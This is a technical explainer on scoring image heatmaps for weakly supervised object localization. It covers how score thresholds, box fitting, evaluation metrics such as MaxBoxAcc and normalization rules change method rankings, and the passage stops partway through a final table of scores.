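# Thresholds and box fitting in overlap scores for image heatmaps

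## From heatmap to overlap score

An image heatmap is a grid of numbers laid over a picture, with higher values where some method places the evidence for a class such as "duck" or "toothbrush". Researchers use heatmaps to explain an image classifier's prediction by marking the parts of the picture that led to it. They also use heatmaps for weakly supervised object localization (WSOL), which means finding an object with a model trained only on class labels for whole images, without boxes or outlines. WSOL is attractive because class labels are much cheaper to collect than boxes.

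In both lines of work, a common way to grade a heatmap is to turn it into a region and measure how much that region overlaps an object marked by a person. This requires choosing several settings that are not part of the heatmap method, such as the threshold for including a pixel in the region and how much overlap is enough. Changing one of these settings can reverse the ranking of two methods even when their heatmaps stay the same.

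### How CAM and Grad-CAM make a heatmap

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the ancestor of most heatmaps in this literature. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In the networks that suit CAM, the last steps are simple: the network averages each final feature map down to one number, multiplies each number by a weight for the class, and adds up the results to get the class score. CAM uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

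M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and wₖ is that map's weight for the class. Summing M over all positions gives the class score, up to a constant factor, so each value of M is one position's contribution to that score.

Many networks do not end this way, so *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the weights from gradients. For each feature map, it calculates how much the class score would change if the value at each position rose a little, then averages these numbers over all positions to get wₖ. It then sets negative values of the weighted sum to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. On a network that suits CAM, the two methods weight the feature maps in the same proportions.

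Both methods give a coarse map. On VGG-16, a standard network of the time, it has 14 × 14 cells.

### The scoring steps

The usual procedure for computing an overlap score starts with an image, a heatmap for one class, and a box that a person drew around the object.

1. Resize the map to the size of the image. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell of a 14 × 14 map stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and interpolation fills in the values between cell centres.
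2. Normalize the map. Raw values differ greatly from image to image, so the scorer rescales each map to a common range, either by dividing by its maximum or by also shifting its minimum to zero.
3. Apply the score threshold τ. Every pixel with a value of at least τ counts as object. Zhou and colleagues cut at 20% of the map's maximum, Selvaraju and colleagues at 15%.
4. Find the connected components, the groups of above-threshold pixels that touch one another. If the head and the tail of an animal pass the threshold and its body does not, there are two.
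5. Draw a box. The usual choice, which *Hide-and-Seek* (2018) takes over from CAM, is the tightest box around the largest component.
6. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of this box and the person's box.
7. Compare the IoU with a second threshold, δ, usually 0.5. The box is correct if its IoU reaches δ.
8. Average over images. The share of images with a correct box is the method's score.

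Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, put the procedure into one formula, which they call box accuracy:

BoxAcc(τ, δ) = (1/N) Σₙ 1[ IoU(box(sₙ, τ), Bₙ) ≥ δ ]

N is the number of images, sₙ the normalized map for image n, and Bₙ the annotated box. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If an image has several annotated boxes, a match with any one of them is enough. The score is the fraction of images that pass, so at δ = 0.5 a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as much as a perfect one, while a box with an IoU of 0.49 counts as a failure.

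Some papers threshold the heatmap but do not fit a box to it. *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization* (2019) compares the thresholded map directly with the annotated box, so that the result does not depend on a rule for drawing boxes. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) cut each map at half its maximum and report the average IoU, without a δ.

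IoU itself is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(P, G) = area(P ∩ G) / area(P ∪ G)

IoU runs from 0 for regions that do not touch to 1 for identical ones. Missing part of the object lowers it by shrinking the shared area, and including extra background lowers it by enlarging the combined area. When one region lies wholly inside the other, IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. At δ = 0.5, a square box centred on a square object therefore passes if its sides are between 71% and 141% of the length of the object's. A box of exactly the right size passes if it is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width.

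### The datasets

Most published scores come from three image datasets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and researchers test localization on its validation images, which come with boxes. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The third is a subset of OpenImages that Choe and colleagues assembled, with 100 classes, 5,000 test images, and masks that mark each object's pixels instead of boxes.

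### Top-1 and GT-known localization

A classifier can produce a heatmap for any class it knows, so the scorer also has to choose which class's map to grade. Under the ImageNet competition rules, set out in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a system names up to five classes, each with a box, and gets credit only if at least one answer has both the right class and a box with an IoU above 0.5. Top-1 localization applies the same rule to the classifier's first answer alone. In GT-known localization (GT for "ground truth"), the scorer takes the heatmap of the true class, whatever the classifier predicted, and checks only the box.

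Top-1 localization error counts an image as wrong if either the class or the box is wrong, so it depends on the classifier as well as the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues report an error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, against 57.20% for CAM on a version of the same network rebuilt to suit it, and they conclude that Grad-CAM localizes better by this measure. But the rebuilt network also classified worse, choosing the wrong class for 33.40% of images against 30.38%. With Grad-CAM, the class was right on 69.62% of images and both class and box were right on 43.49%, so the box was right in 62.5% of the cases where the class was. The same calculation for CAM gives 42.80 out of 66.60, or 64.3%, so CAM was slightly ahead on boxes alone. The comparison is rough, because the two networks got different images right and the two papers used different thresholds for their maps, but the published lead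 seems to come from the classifier and not from the heatmap. The top-1 figure is fair for someone who needs a system that does both jobs, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the maps.

The ranking of networks can also change with the score. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the longer journal version of their study, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) reran CAM on ImageNet with several networks. ResNet50 beat InceptionV3 on top-1 localization, 51.8% to 48.8%, but InceptionV3 was ahead, 65.3% to 64.2%, when the true class was given and τ was set to its best value for each network. Choe, Oh and colleagues argue for GT-known scores because the task is to locate objects, and classification accuracy can go in a separate column.

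### A worked example

Even when the class is fixed, the score threshold can decide the result. For example, suppose the object in a 10 × 10 pixel image is the central 6 × 6 square (36 pixels), and two methods each produce a heatmap.

Map A has a sharp peak. Its value is 1.0 on the central 2 × 2 square, 0.4 on the rest of the central 4 × 4, 0.25 on the rest of the central 6 × 6, and 0.1 elsewhere.

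Map B is broader. Its value is 1.0 on the central 4 × 4 square, 0.6 on the rest of the 6 × 6, 0.3 on the rest of the 8 × 8, and 0.1 elsewhere.

The maps are already the size of the image, so they need no resizing. Both have a maximum of 1.0, so dividing by the maximum doesn't change them. (Also shifting the minimum to zero would change the values and some of the results below.) At any threshold, the remaining pixels form one solid square, so there is one connected component and the box fits it exactly.

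At τ = 0.2, map A keeps everything from 0.25 upwards. This is exactly the 6 × 6 square the object occupies, so the IoU is 36/36 = 1.0. Map B keeps everything from 0.3 upwards, which is the 8 × 8 square. The object lies inside that square, so map B's IoU is lower, at 36/64, or 0.56.

At τ = 0.5, map A keeps only its central 2 × 2 square, for an IoU of 4/36, or 0.11. Map B keeps the 6 × 6 square and has an IoU of 1.0, so it outscores map A by a wider margin.

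Running τ over its whole range gives this:

| Score threshold τ | Region kept by A | IoU of A | Region kept by B | IoU of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | whole image | 0.36 | whole image | 0.36 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.25 | 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 8 × 8 | 0.56 |
| above 0.25, up to 0.3 | 4 × 4 | 0.44 | 8 × 8 | 0.56 |
| above 0.3, up to 0.4 | 4 × 4 | 0.44 | 6 × 6 | 1.00 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 2 × 2 | 0.11 | 6 × 6 | 1.00 |
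| above 0.6, up to 1.0 | 2 × 2 | 0.11 | 4 × 4 | 0.44 |

Map A scores higher than map B only in a narrow range of thresholds, but that range includes 0.15 and 0.2, the thresholds from the Grad-CAM and CAM papers. Each map reaches 1.0 at its own best threshold. Each also ranks every object pixel above every background pixel. In A the lowest object value is 0.25 and the background is 0.1, and in B the lowest object value is 0.6 and the highest background value is 0.3. A score that uses only the order of the pixels, such as pixel average precision, would therefore give both maps a perfect score. Whether the maps are equally useful depends on whether the person using them will know where to set the threshold.

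The result also depends on the IoU threshold δ. With δ = 0.5, both maps pass at τ = 0.2, since B's IoU of 0.56 is enough, and a benchmark would record a tie. At τ = 0.5, only B passes. With δ = 0.7, the ranking reverses as τ changes, because only A passes at τ = 0.2 and only B passes at τ = 0.5.

The gap between best thresholds can be larger for real heatmaps than in the example. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) computed CAM heatmaps with three convolutional networks from the early 2020s. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best threshold averaged 45 for ConvNeXt, 28.5 for RepLKNet and 4.1 for SLaK. ConvNeXt's maps tended to cover the whole bird and some of its surroundings, as map B does, while SLaK's highlighted small parts, as map A does. A shared threshold of 20 would be far too low for ConvNeXt and far too high for SLaK.

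### Localization and faithfulness

An overlap score measures how well a heatmap lines up with an object that a person marked (localization), not whether the heatmap shows what the classifier relied on (faithfulness). A classifier may rely on one part of an object, or on the background, so a faithful heatmap can have a low overlap score.

Choe and colleagues give an example of a perfectly accurate map of the evidence that cannot localize the object. In photographs of ducks on lakes, a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch that shows the duck's feet. Suppose a map gives each patch its true probability of belonging to a duck picture, with invented values of 0.9 for the head, 0.6 for water and 0.4 for the feet. A threshold of 0.4 or less includes the water, and any higher threshold excludes the feet. They prove that a threshold can separate the object from the background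 perfectly only if every part of the object scores at least as high as every part of the background. Maps A and B meet that condition, so a better threshold would fix either of them, but no threshold can fix the duck map.

*Corner Cases* (2025) cut the labelled objects out of ImageNet pictures and filled the holes with an inpainting model. The backgrounds still held cues that helped a classifier predict the label. If a classifier uses such cues, the heatmap with the lower localization score may be the better explanation, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

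*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can also reach a perfect IoU and be unfaithful, if the model used something outside the box and the heatmap follows the human annotation instead. Grad-CAM may be a mild case. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and feature maps position by position. They found that Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's, which can help when the target is a large box. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested both methods on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM had the higher average IoU, 37.75% against 34.81%. HiResCAM did better on two tests of faithfulness, which delete or restore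 pixels in order of their heatmap values and track the class score. Those gaps were small, though, and came from only 180 images.

A study of medical scans separates localization from faithfulness more clearly. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier with an added objective to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The heatmap's peak then fell inside the tumour on 36.02% of images, up from 27.24%, and the share of total heat inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Faithfulness did not improve consistently. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the score on a third test, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The results come from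 one dataset and one random seed, and the localization measures are not IoU, though they rely on the same kind of human annotation. Earlier work had also shown a flaw in the dataset: the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a faithful heatmap could highlight those parts.

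## Fixed thresholds and the re-evaluation of localization methods

In the years after CAM appeared, researchers usually thresholded their heatmaps at a fixed fraction of the maximum, often one taken from an earlier paper. In 2020 Choe and colleagues argued that this practice had helped make progress in localization look greater than it was. They retrained CAM and five of its successors under the same conditions, scored each at its own best threshold, and found no clear improvement over CAM.

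### Where the fixed values came from

Zhou and colleagues used a threshold of 20%, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. *CutMix* (2019) later also used 15% in all its localization experiments. None of the three papers gives a reason for its threshold where it introduces it.

Zhou and colleagues sometimes used more than one box per map. On the ImageNet test set, they divided their five allowed answers among three classes: a tight box and a loose box for each of the two likeliest classes, and a loose box for the third. This lowered top-5 localization error from 42.9% to 37.1% with the same network. Some of the best results in the original CAM paper therefore depended on submitting two guesses at the object's extent.

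The methods that followed CAM mostly kept its way of making a heatmap but changed the training so that the classifier would use more of the object than just its most distinctive part.

- Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images.
- ACoL (adversarial complementary learning) gives the network two classifier heads and erases from the second head's features the region that scored highest in the first.
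- SPG (self-produced guidance) turns the network's own high-scoring and low-scoring regions into rough masks of object and background, and trains on those.
- ADL (attention-based dropout layer) drops the highest-scoring region of a feature map in some of the training steps.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion.

Choe and colleagues compared how each paper says it set the threshold with what its released code does:

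| Method | Threshold in the paper | Threshold in the code |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.2 of the maximum | 0.2 of the maximum |
| HaS | as in CAM, but varies with the network | as in CAM |
| ACoL | as in CAM | unknown, on maps rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| SPG | found by grid search | unknown, on maps rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| ADL | not discussed | 0.2 on maps rescaled from 0 to 1, but varies with the network |
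| CutMix | 0.15 of the maximum | 0.15 on maps rescaled from 0 to 1 |

The paper and the code give the same complete rule only for CAM. For CutMix, both use a threshold of 0.15, but the paper divides the map by its maximum, while the code also shifts the minimum to zero. The same threshold therefore corresponds to a different value in the original map. Anyone who compared these methods' published scores was comparing thresholds as well as heatmaps.

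### The argument against a fixed threshold

The case that Choe and colleagues make has four steps.

1. **Methods distribute their values differently.** CAM's map of a duck has a sharp peak on the face, while HaS and ACoL spread high values over the body. The dataset matters too, since maps on OpenImages tend to be more peaked than maps on ImageNet.
2. **The best threshold therefore differs.** When they plotted box accuracy against τ, the curves peaked in different places for different methods, networks and datasets. In their duck example the best τ was 0.15 for CAM, 0.25 for HaS and 0.35 for ACoL.
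3. **A fixed threshold favours maps that happen to suit it.** A new method can gain simply by moving its values so that 0.2 falls in a better place, even if its map separates the object from the background no better than before.
4. **A score for heatmaps should leave that advantage out.** Each method should get the threshold that suits it best.

The plots support the first two steps, and the third follows from them, as maps A and B in the worked example showed on a small scale. The duck image also shows that a broader map isn't necessarily better. At their best thresholds, HaS reached an IoU of 0.86 and CAM 0.73, but ACoL only 0.66.

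The fourth step is a disputable judgement about what a benchmark is for. Someone with no labelled boxes has to pick a threshold without testing it, so a map that works at 0.2 is more useful to them than one that works equally well at some unknown value. Choe and colleagues think this case is unrealistic because, in their view, the task unavoidably requires some localization labels. If they are right, the same labels can be used to find the threshold, and it makes sense to compare maps at their best thresholds.

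### MaxBoxAcc

To remove the dependence of box accuracy on τ, Choe and colleagues report the highest value that any τ gives:

MaxBoxAcc(δ) = max over τ of BoxAcc(τ, δ)

They set δ to 0.5, as earlier papers had. The maximum is over the whole evaluation set, so the same value of τ applies to every image.

In an invented example with four images, method P draws a correct box on image 1 at thresholds from 0.10 to 0.25, on image 2 from 0.15 to 0.30, on image 3 from 0.20 to 0.40, and on image 4 from 0.45 to 0.60. Method Q draws a correct box on all four images from 0.45 to 0.60 and on none outside that range. At a fixed threshold of 0.20, P scores 75% and Q scores 0%. MaxBoxAcc is still 75% for P, which does best between 0.20 and 0.25, but it is 100% for Q.

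P has a good threshold for each image, but no single threshold works for all four, and this lowers its MaxBoxAcc. So needing an unusual threshold doesn't lower a method's score, as long as roughly the same threshold works for every image.

At δ = 0.5, BoxAcc is what other papers call GT-known localization. Readers can't tell from that name how τ was set, which causes trouble in more recent papers.

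### The re-evaluation

Choe and colleagues tested the six methods on three networks (VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) and three datasets (ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages), for a total of 54 combinations. For each one, they trained with 30 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, and kept the choice that localized best on a separate set of labelled images. The 1,620 trial runs took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. To save computation, they used only a tenth of the training images in the ImageNet trials.

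Every method trained for 10 passes over the data on ImageNet and OpenImages and 50 on CUB, in batches of 32 images. The search ranges were wide enough to cover every workable value, so that prior experience with a method could not give it an advantage. Learning rates, for example, ranged from 0.00001, which is close to no training, to 1, where training always breaks down.

Scores depended heavily on the choice of hyperparameters. On CUB with ResNet50, the standard deviation over the 30 trials was 11.9 points for ACoL and 9.8 for ADL. On CUB, training failed in 43% of ACoL's runs and 37% of SPG's.

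The main results, from the journal version, are averages over the three networks. The rows for the later methods show the difference from CAM in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
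| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Centre baseline | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

The ImageNet column uses MaxBoxAccV2, a revision that averages over three IoU thresholds and uses the best-matching box. The other two columns use pixel average precision, which compares the map with the object's mask and needs no threshold. The last column is a convenient summary, but it averages two different kinds of score, so 64.5 is not a percentage of correct boxes.

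The conference version scored both ImageNet and CUB with the original MaxBoxAcc, and the methods rank differently there. CAM averaged 63.8. HaS scored 0.2 points higher and CutMix 0.1 higher, while ADL scored 0.1 lower, ACoL 0.9 lower and SPG 1.1 lower. The conference version also used the checkpoint that localized best on the separate labelled images. Choe and colleagues later decided this was a mistake, because localization scores fluctuate early in training and the peak is mostly noise. They used the last checkpoint in the journal version.

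No later method clearly beats CAM in either version. The exact order of the methods changes between versions, and neither table has error bars, so gaps of a point or less are weak evidence of a real difference. Dividing each map by its maximum, without the shift to zero, led to the same conclusion.

The averages also hide large differences between networks. On the bird dataset CUB, HaS's MaxBoxAcc was 5.2 points higher than CAM's with VGG, 4.4 points lower with InceptionV3 and 4.9 points higher with ResNet50. A paper that tested HaS on CUB with only one of these networks could have reported a gain or a loss, depending on the network.

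The design has a weakness that favours CAM, because every method got 30 trials but CAM has only two hyperparameters to search (the learning rate and the resolution of the map), while SPG has eight. Thirty random points cover two dimensions far better than they cover eight dimensions, so the search could easily have missed a good setting for SPG. Anyone who wants to use SPG faces the same search, though. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the methods perform for a given amount of tuning, but weaker evidence of the best they can do.

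### The centre baseline

The last row of the table comes from a method that ignores the image. It puts the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) blob in the middle of every picture, with values that fall off towards the edges. The width of the blob doesn't affect either score. For boxes, changing τ can produce a centred square of any size, and the score uses the size that works best over the whole dataset. Pixel average precision depends only on how the pixels are ranked, which is always from the centre outwards.

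Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so this baseline does well. It scores 48.9 on ImageNet, 55.9 on CUB and 46.7 on OpenImages. CAM scores 62.4 on ImageNet, and its 13.5-point lead over the baseline is a better measure of what the network contributed than the raw score.

The baseline also catches failures that would otherwise look like moderate success. In the conference version, 66% of the random hyperparameter choices on CUB gave worse results than the blob. In the journal version, Choe and colleagues also scored several heatmap methods that researchers had designed to explain classifiers, on OpenImages. The best of them reached 57.5, against CAM's 60.5. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient of the class score over noisy copies of the image, scored 44.4 in one variant and 44.9 in another, so a blob in the centre located the objects better. (This says nothing about whether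 SmoothGrad's maps are faithful to the classifier.)

### What earlier papers had reported

In the highest published figures, by contrast, top-1 localization had risen from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% with ADL on CUB, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. GT-known localization on ImageNet with GoogLeNet, an older relative of InceptionV3, had risen from 58.7% with CAM to 60.6% with HaS and 63.0% with ACoL.

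CutMix shows how much such a gain can change in a rerun. The table below compares the published figures for CUB with those Choe and colleagues obtained, all in per cent.

| Network and method | Published top-1 localization | Rerun top-1 localization | Rerun MaxBoxAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CAM | 37.1 | 45.8 | 71.1 |
| VGG, CutMix | 52.5 | 47.0 | 71.9 |
| ResNet50, CAM | 49.4 | 56.1 | 73.2 |
| ResNet50, CutMix | 54.8 | 54.5 | 67.8 |

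With VGG, CutMix's lead over CAM shrinks from 15.4 points to 1.2, or to 0.8 when only the box is scored. With ResNet50, CutMix goes from leading by 5.4 points to trailing CAM. In both cases CAM's score changed more than CutMix's, and it was much higher in the rerun than in the CutMix paper.

The CutMix paper compares CutMix and CAM using the same threshold and training schedule for both. But the table with this comparison also includes figures for HaS, ACoL, SPG and ADL copied from those methods' own papers, which set their thresholds in other ways or did not state them.

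### Four explanations for the gap

Choe and colleagues give four reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones.

Many earlier papers reported top-1 localization, which also depends on the classifier. In the rerun, HaS and ACoL localized worse than CAM but classified better, by 2.8 and 2.3 points on average. On CUB with VGG, ADL's top-1 localization fell from 52.4% in the original paper to 39.2% in the rerun, but its GT-known score was almost the same (75.4% and 75.6%), so the boxes were as good as before. Choe and colleagues attributed the drop to shorter training, which had left the classifier weaker.

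Earlier scores depended on both the quality of the heatmap and how well the chosen threshold suited it. Using the best threshold τ for each method removes the effect of a poorly chosen threshold.

Methods described as learning without bounding boxes had used boxes to choose their settings, some more than others. The HaS threshold came from "observing a few qualitative results" and the SPG threshold from a grid search, and several papers compared settings on the test images. In the rerun, every method had the same labelled images for choosing its settings.

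Choe and colleagues found that the number of training passes and the batch size alone could change MaxBoxAcc by about 10 points. Most papers did not publish these settings. The CutMix paper did, and it reported 600 passes on CUB, twelve times as many as their re-evaluation allowed. Training every method for the same number of passes is fair in one sense, but a method that makes training harder by hiding or mixing parts of the images may need more passes before it improves results.

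The study doesn't measure how much thresholding alone contributed, because it changed all four things at once. Training budget by itself has an effect as large as most of the disputed gains. To isolate the threshold, one would have to score the same trained networks' maps at a fixed τ and at the best τ, with everything else unchanged. The curves of box accuracy against τ contain some of this information, but Choe and colleagues did not use them to estimate the threshold's contribution to any published gain. Their argument shows that a fixed threshold can create an apparent improvement, but how often this happened between 2016 and 2019 is unknown.

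A more recent paper, *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025), comes closer to the missing comparison. Oh and Noh add a second output branch to a trained classifier, train it to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and make the heatmap from that branch. They scored the maps on ImageNet using GT-known localization, with τ fixed at 0.2, and MaxBoxAccV2, with thresholds tried in steps of 0.001. Each cell below gives the score for ordinary Grad-CAM, then the score with the new branch.

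| Network and training | GT-known, τ = 0.2 | MaxBoxAccV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.28 → 53.61 | 57.04 → 57.98 |
| InceptionV3 | 46.35 → 45.18 | 52.30 → 53.06 |
| VGG-16, unweighted training | 49.02 → 12.45 | 52.49 → 44.17 |

For ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, the new branch lowers Grad-CAM's score at the fixed threshold and raises it at the best threshold. These changes are only one or two points, and the two scores also use different IoU thresholds and choose boxes differently, so the reversal may not be due to τ.

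The VGG-16 row is harder to explain that way. It comes from a side experiment in which Oh and Noh left out a weighting that compensates for the rarity of positive examples. The loss is almost 37 points at τ = 0.2 but about 8 at the best threshold. The scores at these two thresholds differ by almost 32 points, compared with less than 8 in all of their other ImageNet results, so most of the loss at τ = 0.2 probably comes from the threshold. The result looks more like a moderate loss of localization with a large shift in the best threshold than the severe loss Oh and Noh describe.

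### After the re-evaluation

The conclusion that nothing clearly beats CAM dates from 2020 to 2022 and covers methods published up to 2019, tested on three convolutional networks. The journal version adds one method from 2020, GC-Net, which did much worse than CAM on ImageNet. The conclusion doesn't rule out better methods, and other researchers soon reported gains under the new scores.

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *MinMaxCAM*, accepted the criticism of the fixed 0.2 threshold and used MaxBoxAcc with the same labelled images for tuning. Their method keeps the classifier's learned features and adjusts only the weights that combine them into a map, so that the map covers more of the object and less of the background. It beat CAM by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 12.8 on CUB with VGG16, and by 2.5 and 4.8 with ResNet50.

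An unsuitable threshold for CAM cannot explain these gains, because CAM was also scored at its best threshold. Differences in training might explain part of them. Wang and colleagues copied the CAM scores for these two networks from the earlier study, which used batches of 32 images, but trained their own networks with batches of 50 or 60. The gain on CUB with VGG16 also drops to 6.5 points under MaxBoxAccV2, so about half of it depends on the choice of box score.

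Recent papers use the new scores alongside the old ones. Six papers from 2025 and 2026, not selected systematically, show this mix: *TeD-Loc* (2025), *Pro2SAM* (2025), *Region-CAM* (2025), the paper by Oh and Noh, *TriLite* (2026), and *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026).

| Paper | Localization scores it reports |
|---|---|
| *TeD-Loc* | top-1, top-5, MaxBoxAcc |
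| *Pro2SAM* | top-1, top-5, GT-known, MaxBoxAccV2 |
| *Region-CAM* | top-1, top-5 |
| Oh and Noh | top-1, GT-known, MaxBoxAccV2, pixel average precision |
| *TriLite* | top-1, top-5, GT-known |
| *Learning from Synthetic Data* | MaxBoxAccV2 |

Four of the six use MaxBoxAcc or its revision, and the most recent of them runs the evaluation code that Choe and colleagues released. Five still report top-1 localization, the score that Choe and colleagues most wanted to replace. *Region-CAM* instead acknowledges that the results depend on τ and reports that its method outperforms three others whichever threshold is applied. When that holds, it is stronger evidence than a lead at each method's best threshold, because the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of τ.

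Scores with the same name may not be comparable, and the difference is often visible only in a paper's implementation details. *TeD-Loc* treats MaxBoxAcc and GT-known localization as two names for one score, but Oh and Noh's GT-known column fixes τ at 0.2. *Pro2SAM* reports MaxBoxAccV2 at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while the original definition uses 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

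## Normalizing the map before thresholding

Choosing the best τ for each method doesn't change how its maps are normalized. In their main re-evaluation, Choe and colleagues used min-max normalization for every map. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, scored the same six methods under four normalization rules, again with the best τ for each. On CUB, changing the rule raised HaS's score by seven points and put it ahead of CAM.

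### Four normalization rules

In the table below, s is a pixel's raw value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the same map. Pₚ is the p-th percentile, the value at or below which p per cent of the map's pixels fall.

| Rule | Normalized value | Raw value at which τ cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Max | s / max | τ · max |
| Min-max | (s − min) / (max − min) | min + τ (max − min) |
| Percentile as a standard for thresholding (PaS) | (s − min) / (P₉₀ − min) | min + τ (P₉₀ − min) |
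| Inferior value removal (IVR) | (s − Pₚ) / (max − Pₚ) | Pₚ + τ (max − Pₚ) |

As the last column shows, normalizing the map is equivalent to setting a different raw threshold for each image. Normalization methods use different statistics of the map, so different extreme values can distort the threshold.

Max normalization depends only on the peak, so a very low background value has no effect on it, but a very high peak raises the cutoff and shrinks the region. Min-max normalization depends on both the minimum and the maximum, so outliers at either end affect it.

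PaS ties the threshold to a percentile of the map's values instead of the maximum, which makes it less sensitive to high peaks. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) observes that the strongest parts of many feature maps fall on the same small area, such as an animal's head. When the maps are summed, the values there can be so high that a threshold set at a fixed fraction of the maximum excludes the rest of the animal. In one pair of maps, a threshold tied to the maximum kept 23% of the pixels in the first and 40% in the second, while a threshold tied to the 90th percentile kept about 35% in both.

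PaS handles small objects poorly. If an object covers much less than a tenth of the image, the 90th percentile may be a background value. Bae and colleagues noticed that even the 80th percentile can be close to zero in such images, and considered only percentiles of 80 and above.

As defined, PaS is a threshold of 0.35 × P₉₀, not a normalization, and it doesn't subtract the minimum. Kim and colleagues report that the released code does subtract the minimum first. They tested that version, and it is the one in the table. Subtracting the minimum makes PaS sensitive to low outliers.

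Kim and colleagues introduced IVR, which subtracts the p-th percentile instead of the minimum, so a few exceptionally low pixels cannot move the rest of the map. With p = 0, IVR is the same as min-max normalization.

### Why the best threshold does not remove the effect

All four rules preserve the order of a map's pixel values. If τ can take any value, every rule therefore allows the same set of regions, and the choice of rule cannot change the best possible IoU for a single image.

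Let r be the ratio min/max for an image with a positive maximum. Min-max normalization with a threshold of τ selects the same pixels in that image as max normalization with a threshold of r + τ(1 − r). Because a benchmark applies one τ to all its images, adjusting τ can exactly offset a change of normalization only if r is the same for every image.

Map A from the earlier worked example shows how large the shift can be. Its object is the central 6 × 6 square of a 10 × 10 image, with values of at least 0.25 on the object and 0.1 on the background. We now set one corner pixel to −1.

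The maximum is still 1.0, so max normalization leaves the values as they are. At τ = 0.2 the largest component is still the 6 × 6 square, and the IoU is 1.0. Min-max normalization maps −1 to 0 and raises the background from 0.1 to 0.55. At τ = 0.2 every pixel except the corner is now above the threshold, so the box covers the whole image. The IoU is 36/100, or 0.36.

A higher τ would correct the box for this image but make the boxes for others wrong. Suppose a dataset has two images, one with the original map A and one with the altered corner. The table gives the thresholds at which each rule produces the correct 6 × 6 box.

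| Rule | Original map A | Map A with corner at −1 | Correct boxes at the best shared τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | above 0.10, up to 0.25 | above 0.10, up to 0.25 | 2 of 2 |
| Min-max | above 0, up to 0.17 | above 0.55, up to 0.63 | 1 of 2 |
| PaS, with the minimum subtracted | above 0, up to 0.50 | above 0.79, up to 0.89 | 1 of 2 |
| IVR, p = 45 | above 0, up to 0.17 | above 0, up to 0.17 | 2 of 2 |

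At δ = 0.5, MaxBoxAcc is therefore 100% under max normalization and IVR but 50% under the other two rules, even with the best τ for each rule. PaS in its original form, 0.35 × P₉₀, would also get both boxes right. The 90th percentile is 0.4 in both maps, so the threshold is 0.14, which lies between the object and background values.

A high outlier reverses the advantage. If one of map A's four central pixels rises from 1 to 4, max normalization at τ = 0.2 cuts at a raw value of 0.8 and keeps only the central 2 × 2 square, for an IoU of 0.11. The original form of PaS still cuts at 0.14, for an IoU of 1.0.

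Kim and colleagues found that many real maps contain a small patch of very low values, which they call a sinkhole. They plotted the lowest and highest values of every map that HaS produced on CUB with VGG16. Under min-max normalization, at the best τ for δ = 0.7, almost every image with a minimum below −0.07 failed. Many more of these images succeeded when the same heatmaps were max-normalized, so the failures came from the rescaling.

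### Scores on CUB, ImageNet and OpenImages

Kim and colleagues trained with the hyperparameters that Choe and colleagues had found, so the comparison does not depend on a new search. The CUB scores below are MaxBoxAccV2, averaged over VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet50.

| Method | Min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.1 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
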